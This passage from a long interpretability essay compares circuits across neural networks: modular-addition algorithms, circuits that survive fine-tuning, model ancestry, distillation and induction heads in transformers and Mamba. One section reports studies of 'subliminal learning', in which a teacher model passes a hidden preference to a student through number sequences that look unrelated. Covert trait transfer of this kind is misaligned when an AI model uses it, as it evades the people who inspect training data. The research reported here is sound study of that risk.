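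$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(15^\circ(a-b)\big)\big| \cdot \cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 1 for $1+1$ and 0.5 for $9+5$. It is 0 for $10+4$, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle. Every answer then gets the same score and the algorithm fails. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

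In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59: an ordinary one-layer transformer and one whose attention was fixed so that it could not vary with the input. They concluded that the first used the clock algorithm and the second the pizza algorithm. In the second network, but not the first, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs. They also measured how similar the scores' sensitivities to the two inputs were, because averaging the inputs makes these sensitivities equal and multiplying them generally does not. The similarity was 99% in the second network and 33% in the first.

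They then trained networks with designs between the two. Networks with weak attention mostly fitted the pizza description and networks with strong attention the clock description, with a fairly sharp switch between them. In wider networks, the switch came at stronger attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, so a large share fitted neither description.

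### One geometry or two

McCracken and colleagues reconciled the clock and pizza algorithms by describing both in less detail. Their template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and by 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same. In the networks, each neuron responds to a band of nearby answers, and combining several bands identifies the right answer. The team compares clock and pizza to two versions of a standard search program, one written with a list and the other with a queue.

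This description makes a testable prediction, though it is so broad that it might seem as uninformative as "eats carrion". If the template is right, the number of different circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The team tested prime and composite moduli over several orders of magnitude and found a close fit.

In December 2025, much of the same team went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), arguing that networks with fixed and ordinary attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock of Zhong and colleagues does not arise naturally. They treated all the neurons that share a circle as one group and examined the shape their inputs form over every pair of numbers.

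The clock algorithm predicts that $9 + 5$ and $1 + 1$ land on the same point on the rim, because both make 2. The pizza algorithm predicts two separate points on the same line. The team downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock and found the disc associated with the pizza algorithm, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of networks, those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention had very similar distributions of neurons.

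They also offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose each first-layer neuron responds to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves are aligned, the neurons' activity forms the disc, and if they are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus appeared in networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or averaging them. Because adding coordinates flattens the torus into the disc, the team regards both as part of one family.

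The argument is limited because the theorem assumes an idealized neuron and the main comparisons concern the first layer of small networks that add. The small remaining difference between the two attention designs was statistically significant. A shared disc in the first layer also doesn't explain the different sensitivities that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output. Not all researchers have adopted the new account. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes the standard network as running the clock algorithm.

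| Description | Do "clock" and "pizza" networks match? |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Yes |
| Sensitivity of the scores to each input | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| General strategy of intersecting bands of answers | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the activity just after attention | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, the same according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
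| Which circles the network uses | Often not, even between seeds of one design |

Part of the dispute is therefore about the grain of description, but the shape after attention is a factual question. Both sides describe that stage of the network at the same level, so at most one can be right about whether $9+5$ and $1+1$ land on the same spot. Stating the grain makes this disagreement testable but does not settle it.

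Some differences also come from the analyst's choice of coordinates. Earlier work reported that networks use every frequency for modular multiplication, whereas they use only a few for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers had labeled the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, each nonzero number is a power of 3, so 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$. Multiplying them adds the exponents, giving $3^6 \equiv 1$. Relabeling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the apparent difference in algorithm disappears.

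As with gene circuits, a finer description lowers the odds of a match. There are 29 distinct circles for addition modulo 59. If each network used three, with every combination equally likely, the chance that two networks used the same three would be 1 in 3,654.

### Measuring sameness by degrees

Sun and Toneva compare two models without first identifying their algorithms. They alter parts of each model that play no role in the task, producing variants that should work the same way as the original. Then they check whether a variant's internal activity is closer to its own original than to the other model. The score is 0 if it always is, and 1 if it is closer only about half the time, which means the two models are indistinguishable.

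The researchers first tried this on transformers with known programs for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and the researchers made 100 variants of each. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01. The method can therefore measure partial similarity between programs, which a yes-or-no judgment cannot.

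They then tested language models on completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia, a family of open models. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters matched, so the researchers suggest that studying the smaller one would be enough to interpret the larger on this task.

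Larger models in the family use more components for the same job. Comparative neuroanatomists see something similar in animals. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* (2026) explains that they can match a brain region in birds with one in mammals as a whole, by its position in the embryo, even when it develops into a different number of parts in each.

The language-model test relied on earlier work that had located the circuit in both families, because the researchers needed to know which components they could safely alter. Their method can check whether two examined models match, but predicting the circuit in an unexamined model still requires a warrant.

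## Networks that inherit their weights

The simplest reason to expect two networks to share a circuit is that one derives from the other. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new data, pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging. In each case the new model starts with inherited circuits, and those that survive are homologous in the ordinary biological sense.

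### Why a copy keeps its ancestor's layout

Fine-tuning turns each weight matrix $W_0$ of the original model into $W_0 + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is usually small. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method, keeps $W_0$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices. $\Delta W$ is a multiple of their product.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how close such copies stay. They took an image network trained on ordinary photographs, fine-tuned copies of it on other kinds of picture, and compared these with networks trained on the new pictures from random weights. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned copies was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, they also compared the networks' internal activity, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. In an early group of layers,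 the two copies scored 0.82 and the two networks trained from scratch scored 0.009. In the last group, the copies scored only 0.16, so even networks that start from the same weights can differ a good deal near the output.

Next they moved in a straight line from one trained network, with weights $\Theta$, to another, with weights $\tilde\Theta$, and tested the networks along the way:

$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde\Theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

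Performance held up along the whole straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same trained network, but it collapsed partway between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. The midpoint of the line is the average of the two networks' weights, which explains why merging by averaging suits models fine-tuned from the same trained network.

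The same result helps explain why circuits keep their positions. The heads in a layer can be reordered without changing what the layer computes, so 12 heads have about 479 million equivalent orders, and training from random weights can produce any of them. Fine-tuning starts from one of these orders, and reaching another would generally require passing through networks that perform badly. If the third head of a layer retrieved names before fine-tuning, the third head is therefore the one to check for that function afterwards.

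### One circuit in four models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this on Meta's language model Llama-7B. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then names one box, and the model has to say what is in it. To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from an unrelated prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They found 90 attention heads this way and pruned them to 72.

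The heads form four groups. The first seems to gather information about how the statements are laid out, the second computes the position of the right object, the third carries that position to the end of the text, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object.

The team then took three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, either by other developers or by the team itself. In each, they kept the same 72 heads, identified by layer and head number, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

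| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. In the two arithmetic models, the inherited heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B.

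The original 72 heads did not account for all of the improvement. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models again from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, including nearly all of those 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. The researchers also copied the output of the object-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both models processed the same prompt, and Llama's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. This can work only if the two models encode the information in compatible ways.

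The results cover one task, and the researchers left in place the layers' other main components, the MLPs (small networks that process each position separately). The results therefore show that the pattern of heads survived, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the mechanism.

### What further training changes

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had used tasks the original model could already do. They chose mathematical tasks on which models such as Pythia-1.4B did badly before fine-tuning. Most of the circuit components remained after fine-tuning, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Most of the new components appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers barely changed. The difficulty of the task may not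 fully explain the disagreement, because Llama-7B's 66% accuracy in Prakash and colleagues' study also left plenty of room to improve. That study mainly checked whether the old heads kept their functions, and a head can keep its function while some of its inputs change.

Some apparent change is also an artifact of measurement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examined anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, in Llama and Qwen models and in versions of them trained further to follow instructions. The original and tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of their most important connections. The circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared only slightly more, 66% to 71%.

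*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses of heads. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model further on science questions and identified the heads it used before and after. After two passes through the data, supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, had kept 59% of the original heads. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers of its own, had kept 72.5%. A second count in the study gives 52% and 68%.

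These figures are weaker evidence of inheritance than they seem. The original circuit contained 297 heads, more than half of those in the model, and the circuit after supervised training contained 46% of the model's heads. A random 46% of the heads would include, on average, 46% of the original circuit, so 52% is barely better than chance. The researchers also ran the search separately on each version of the model, so part of the loss may be noise in the search. They studied only one model and say the result needs testing on others.

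In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied models trained further to reason step by step. In a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads stayed active and many new ones joined them. Supervised training on worked solutions also added many heads, mostly in the middle and later layers of a Qwen model but in the early and middle layers of a Llama model. Reinforcement learning added few. Knowing the original circuit therefore allows a fair guess about the old heads but helps much less with the new ones.

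Changes also concentrate in what the further training is meant to teach. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Both versions stored facts in the same locations. The direction in their internal activity that separates true statements from false ones was also nearly the same, and researchers could use the original model's direction to steer the tuned one. The direction associated with refusing requests was different and transferred poorly, so studying refusal in the original model would reveal little about refusal in the assistant trained from it.

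Claims that a feature is new also need some care. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary of concepts for two models and sorts the entries into those found in both models and those found in only one. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a crosscoder can label a concept as exclusive to the tuned model when the original model represents the same concept through a different combination of entries.

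Small losses add up over many rounds of fine-tuning. If each round keeps 90% of a circuit's connections, and the losses in different rounds are independent, a model has 90% of its ancestor's connections after one round, 66% after four, and 35% after ten. A long round can also remove more of the circuit than a short one. In experiments by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, models that had learned more of the new task kept less of the old circuit, and the decline was steeper with supervised training.

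### Recovering family trees

Using any of this requires knowing which models are related, and developers often don't say. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, lacked information about their ancestry, and worked out how to recover it from the weights alone.

For two models $u$ and $v$ with $L$ layers, they average the distance between corresponding weight matrices:

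$$\ell(u,v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert u_l - v_l\rVert_2$$

In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models on the true family tree. Because the distance is the same in both directions, it doesn't show which model is the parent. To determine that, the researchers used the number of extreme values among the weights, which tends to grow during a model's first, broad training and shrink during specialized fine-tuning.

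In a test on 105 fine-tuned image models with the same architecture, descended from five unrelated ancestors, the method sorted the models into the five families without error and recovered 94% of the parent-child links. Pruning 90% of the models' weights lowered its accuracy by only 4%. Results for merged models, which have two or more parents, were only preliminary.

Distinguishing inherited similarities from convergent ones matters most for models with the same architecture, which could resemble each other because they descend from a common ancestor or because the architecture favors the same solutions. Biologists have to reconstruct long-dead ancestors to make this distinction, but for public models, comparing the weights usually shows whether they share an ancestor.

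Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models from one family were more alike than models picked at random, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If the changes between generations were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. They concluded that developers push their models in the same directions, for example toward English and away from other languages. They measured similarity in the models' descriptions, such as licenses and supported languages, so their result does not show that circuits follow the same pattern.

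Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a network on X-rays. In every group of layers they compared, the two copies were more similar to each other than one of them was to the original network. In the early group, the similarity score was 0.82 between the two copies and 0.46 between a copy and the original. Because both copies learned from the same X-rays, they probably acquired some features in parallel in addition to those they inherited. If two chat models from one ancestor share a circuit, a researcher still has to examine the ancestor before calling the circuit inherited.

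### Learning from another model's outputs

A model can also acquire traits from a model it does not descend from. In distillation, as *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019) defines it, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". This resembles gene transfer between bacteria, in that a family tree no longer predicts which traits each one has. But a bacterium receives a working gene, which it can read because nearly all life uses the same genetic code, whereas the student receives only the teacher's outputs and has to develop its own way of producing them. Matching outputs does not ensure that the student copies the teacher's circuits, so *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective for copying a chosen circuit.

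*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared how GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2 continue a series of numbers. Three heads in the student had the same functions as heads in the teacher. One teacher head, which detects repeated elements, had no counterpart, and one MLP in the student combined the functions of two in the teacher. The student also depended more heavily on individual components. Disabling its number-detecting head cut its preference for the right answer by 88%, compared with 33% for the corresponding head in the teacher.

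The positions of the matching heads suggest that the student inherited them through copied weights rather than acquiring them through distillation. The teacher's three heads were numbers 4, 11 and 1 in their layers, and so were the student's. With 12 heads per layer, the chance of three such matches would be 1 in 1,728 if positions were random. *The Privileged Students* (2024) explains that DistilBERT, a student of another model, began with weights copied from its teacher. If DistilGPT2 did too, its matching heads descend directly from the teacher's. The other head may be missing because its layer was never copied, though Haskins and Adams suggest that the student dropped it as unimportant.

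### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another, seemingly only if the two shared an ancestor. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when teacher and student came from different starting models.

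A simplified version of their explanation runs as follows. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A student that takes a step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

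$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. This guarantee fails if the student has different starting weights, because its $J$ is then different. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a mechanistic version of the same idea, in which a pattern in the numbers can lead the student to a love of cats only if the student's internal structures link the two as the teacher's do.

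Later experiments partly support this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), no preference passed between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Students that learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a Nemotron model trained on such a teacher's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

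Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that common descent is not strictly necessary for a student to pick up a teacher's preference for an animal. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a student as having picked up the preference if it favored the animal more than every control student did.

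| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, and the strongest cases came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. This would explain why smaller tests had missed the transfer. In OLMo models, sharing random starting weights gave no advantage over sharing training data, but students that started from the teacher's own trained model again showed far more transfer than the rest.

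How much a shared ancestor helps depends on what the student receives. When Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's full output probabilities instead of a list of numbers, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, with no consistent benefit from a shared ancestor. The full probabilities contain much more information about the teacher, including the probability it assigns to the animal's name at each point. Removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer.

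The results of the number experiments also depend on the setup. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA matrices and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, whereas Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found that it mostly disappeared when the student's instructions during testing differed from those during training. All these studies measured the student's behavior, and a student that has come to like cats may not represent that preference the way its teacher does.

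## Shared architecture

The 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied each began training from random weights, which contain no induction heads, so none inherited its circuits from another. Yet every ordinary model with two or more layers developed induction heads. The models did share an architecture, which might explain why the heads recur.

### One kit, many origins

A transformer has the parts for an induction circuit before training starts, namely attention heads in several layers and a residual stream that connects them. Training only has to find weights that make these parts form the circuit.

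Separately trained transformers are therefore a case of parallelism. They did not inherit the circuit from an earlier network, but like the *Anolis* lizards, they developed the same feature many times from a shared starting point, which in their case is the architecture. They are good evidence about the next transformer, but much weaker evidence about a network with a different architecture.

Whether induction heads in different transformers are homologous depends on the account of homology. On the taxic account, homologous traits come from a common ancestor, and two transformers trained from separate random weights don't have one. The closest thing they have is their shared architecture, which contains no induction heads before training. On this account, the similarity is therefore a homoplasy.

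The developmental account may allow homology. Ramsey and Peterson allow it when the module that builds a trait is continuous along the line of descent. For transformers, the module would be the attention layers, and the line would run back through earlier designs to the original transformer of 2017. But a developmental module reliably builds its trait, while attention layers build nothing until someone trains them on suitable data. Anyone who calls the heads developmentally homologous therefore has to count the training procedure, and perhaps the training text, among the inherited resources.

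One could also object that networks don't inherit architectures. They don't reproduce, and engineers who reuse the transformer layout are copying a design, as a carmaker might copy a gearbox. One reply uses Novick's thin notion of homology, under which any copying that produces branching patterns can count as descent. Engineers copy code and change a few details, others copy the changed version, and the designs branch. These copies can also be exact, which is rare in biological inheritance.

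A more serious difficulty is that engineers choose what to copy. They combine parts from unrelated designs, so lineages often merge, and they keep the designs that perform well. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* that researchers have used tests of how well a model recalls earlier text to guide the design of new architectures, including one called Based. If a new architecture supports an induction circuit, that may be because its designers would otherwise have dropped the architecture, in which case the shared architecture is partly an effect of a shared task.

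### Why plain attention takes two layers

According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), an ordinary transformer needs two attention layers because B and the final A in a sequence A B … A share no information at first.

A very large single layer might still do the job by some other route. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this becomes expensive as the text gets longer. Their proof uses sequences like this one:

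$$0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?$$

The first, third, fifth and seventh symbols are slots, and an arbitrary bit follows each slot. One slot holds a question mark, and another question mark ends the sequence. The correct final output is 1, because 1 followed the earlier question mark.

In a single attention layer, the last position computes a weighted average over the whole sequence. The contribution of each position depends only on the symbol there and its place in the sequence, so the output of a head has the form

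$$Y = \frac{S_{\text{bits}} + S_{\text{other}}}{Z_{\text{bits}} + Z_{\text{other}}}$$

where $S$ is a sum of weighted values and $Z$ a sum of weights. Moving the first question mark to another slot changes $S_{\text{other}}$ and $Z_{\text{other}}$ but leaves $S_{\text{bits}}$ and $Z_{\text{bits}}$ as they were. The layer has to give the right answer wherever the question mark is, so these two totals, taken over all the heads, must together record every bit in the sequence. If the layer has $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, it therefore needs

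$$h \cdot m \cdot p \ge c\,n$$

for sequences of length $n$ and some constant $c$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$.

The theorem describes what happens as texts grow, so it doesn't rule out a single layer handling short ones. In the smallest version of GPT-2, 12 heads per layer times 768 dimensions times 16 bits of precision is 147,456, far more than the 1,024 tokens the model can read at once. The evidence that ordinary single layers fail in practice is experimental. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained one-layer attention models to recall which value had followed a given key. The models got about 2% right, and making them wider did not help.

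The circuit also needs a way to find the previous position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer that encodes the distance between tokens learns to attend to the previous token however long the text is. It also gives a three-layer construction that uses no position information.

The two-layer requirement disappears with a small change to attention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* describes retrieval from earlier text as "write-then-read". The writing stage follows the same local rule everywhere, such as tagging each token with its predecessor, so a designer can build it into the attention layer. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, did this by letting each head blend the key and value at a position with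 those of the position before:

$$\hat{k}_s = \alpha_1 k_s + \alpha_2 k_{s-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_s = \beta_1 v_s + \beta_2 v_{s-1}$$

This adds four learned numbers per head. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the head matches on the previous token and copies the current one, as an induction head does. Xu and colleagues proved that one such head can compute induction exactly.

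They then trained models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. One layer with shifting learned induction perfectly and much faster than two standard layers, while one standard layer did poorly. The benefit was specific to induction, as shifting neither helped nor hurt on a test of memorizing which token follows a particular pair.

Olsson and colleagues had already found that a similar change to the keys let a single layer form induction heads. Together, the two studies trace the two-layer requirement to one feature of standard attention, which takes a position's key and value from the same token. A researcher who studies a transformer with built-in shifting should still expect induction but has no reason to expect a separate previous-token head.

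### What the architecture leaves open

Even when the architecture requires two stages, it may not determine which layers they occupy. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can place them in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained such models on a task that only an induction circuit could solve. Three induction circuits competed, and the initial weights influenced which one won. The paper identified the winner by keeping one circuit at a time and checking which version of the model still predicted well. Networks with the same architecture, data and task can therefore differ in which layers carry out the two stages.

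Some variants of attention may limit where circuits form. In multi-head latent attention, a layer computes its keys and values from one compressed vector per position. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined all 192 heads of one such model and found five induction heads, all in layer 12, while the previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient to keep induction heads together. That is a guess based on a single model, and the heads could also have ended up in one layer by chance.

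*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared two families of models. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, whereas in Qwen2.5 several heads share them (grouped-query attention). Disabling two to six components broke the induction circuit in all three Qwen2.5 models, even though the largest was 14 times the size of the smallest. In Pythia, the circuit spread over more heads as the models grew. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but the two families also differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison cannot show that attention is the cause.

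The same study found no functional induction heads in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, which is surprising given Olsson and colleagues' survey. Pythia-160M may be a real exception, or the study's measure may have missed weak heads.

### Induction in Mamba

The best way to separate architecture from task is to change the first and keep the second. In place of attention heads, each layer of the state-space model Mamba keeps a running state and updates it at every position:

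$$h_i = a_i \odot h_{i-1} + b_i$$

Here $a_i$ controls how much of each part of the old state the layer keeps, and $b_i$ is what it adds. Both depend on the current input. The layer cannot reread earlier tokens, so any information it uses later must be in the state. Before each update, a short convolution blends the current token's vector with those of the few tokens before it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the induction circuit in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They gave it texts of the form A B … A, replaced B with another token, and copied the resulting activations into the run on the original text, one part of the model at a time. A part mattered if this lowered the model's score for B as the next token.

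The state in layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect. Its crucial input arrived one position after B, where the convolution had merged information from A and B. When A appears again, Mamba uses it to retrieve B from the state. A transformer stores the link between A and B at B, so Wang and colleagues called the difference "off-by-one". They noted that Mamba could in principle do the same, and they did not know why it stores the link one position later.

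The two circuits match at the level of the algorithm. Both store a token together with its predecessor and look it up later. They differ in their components and in where they store the link between the two tokens. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits only qualitatively.

They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many patterns that are each active only occasionally, to compare the features of Mamba and Pythia-160M. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models also learned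 from the same collection of text, divided into the same tokens, so the similarity may come more from the data than from anything the two architectures share.

### Why the verdict on Mamba changed

Arora and colleagues at first reached a different conclusion about Mamba. They trained small models of several architectures on associative recall. In this task, the model sees a sequence of key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by one of the keys, "C", and has to answer with its value, "3".

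To see how each model did this, they corrupted the key in the sequence so the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activity at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value ("3") brought the answer back, the first layer had stored the link there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring it at the final "C" brought the answer back, the first layer had already fetched the answer.

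Attention models reached 100% accuracy and Based reached 99%, and both linked keys to values at the value. Mamba reached 91%, but the researchers recovered its answer by restoring activity at the final key. They classed this as direct retrieval, in which the model finds the answer only at the end without first linking keys to values, and concluded that most state-space models do not learn induction.

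In a later version of the paper, they reversed their conclusion about Mamba. Interventions showed that the convolution in its first layer moves both the key and its value to the next key in the sequence. In "A 2 C 3 F", the link between C and 3 ends up at F, the same off-by-one position that Wang and colleagues found. The first layer's state then supplies the answer when the final "C" arrives. Both steps happen inside one layer, so a test applied only between layers, and only at the key, the value and the final key, detected the finished answer but not the steps before it.

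The new conclusion that Mamba performs induction also depends on how induction is defined. Arora and colleagues define it as two stages, storing an association and then retrieving it. Mamba fits that definition even though it stores the association somewhere unusual. A definition that required the association to be stored at the value would still exclude Mamba.

Removing the short convolutions stopped Mamba from learning associative recall, which supports the new account. But on a second task, in which the linked words can be several tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", Mamba without convolutions still reached 93.4%. It stored the link at the value and retrieved it in the second layer, as attention models do. So one architecture can produce either arrangement, depending on the task and whether it has a convolution.

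Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) examines how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head gathers each answer option into that option's last token, and a head in the next layer reads those tokens and selects an option. A version of the model cut to its first 18 layers, with only these two heads kept in the last two, scored 66%. Without either head it scored about 25%, which is chance. The two heads form a different circuit from the induction circuit but follow the same write-then-read pattern.

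Bick and colleagues found the same two stages in two Mamba models. Accuracy did not fall when they restricted the chosen heads (for Mamba, the channels that mix information across positions) to gathering information within an option or reading the summaries. Mamba did the second stage less sharply. The cut-down Llama needed one head for that stage, and a cut-down Falcon-Mamba needed four and kept less of its original accuracy.

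One of the two Mamba models, Llamba, is weak evidence of independent origin because its developers distilled it from Llama, and its heads appeared in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence. Bick and colleagues attributed their early disagreement with Arora and colleagues to Arora's use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. The later correction suggests that the choice of where to test also mattered, since even a shallow Mamba model turned out to perform two-stage induction.

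### Recall in a single layer

Okpekpe and Orvieto also tested one-layer recurrent models on a harder version of associative recall, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and several questions per sequence.

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without its gating | 98% |

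The second row is consistent with Xu and colleagues' result, since a convolution also gives each position access to its neighbors. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that applying the convolution to only the keys or only the values was enough.

The fourth row conflicts with Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba needs its convolution for associative recall. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training), and that earlier comparisons had missed that range. The tasks also differed, and nobody seems to have compared the two setups directly.

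A single Mamba layer may use yet another mechanism if it can manage recall without a convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto saw no clear sign that induction heads form in recurrent models, whose error mostly fell smoothly during training, although Mamba's error had a bump like the one in attention models. These learning curves are weaker evidence than Arora and colleagues' interventions because they don't show where a model stores information.

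Some architectures do not learn recall. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on a recall task, and it scored 0.5%, no better than guessing. Mamba could do the task, though less precisely than a transformer, and it was more accurate than the transformer at tracking a hidden process that changes over time. As with marsupials and cat-like skulls, a useful solution may be out of reach from some starting points, at least with the training procedure used.

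### Hybrid models

Hybrid models contain both state-space and attention layers, so either type could do the retrieval. *Jamba*, a 2024 paper that introduced a well-known hybrid, reported that pure Mamba models struggled with in-context learning while the hybrid behaved much like a transformer.

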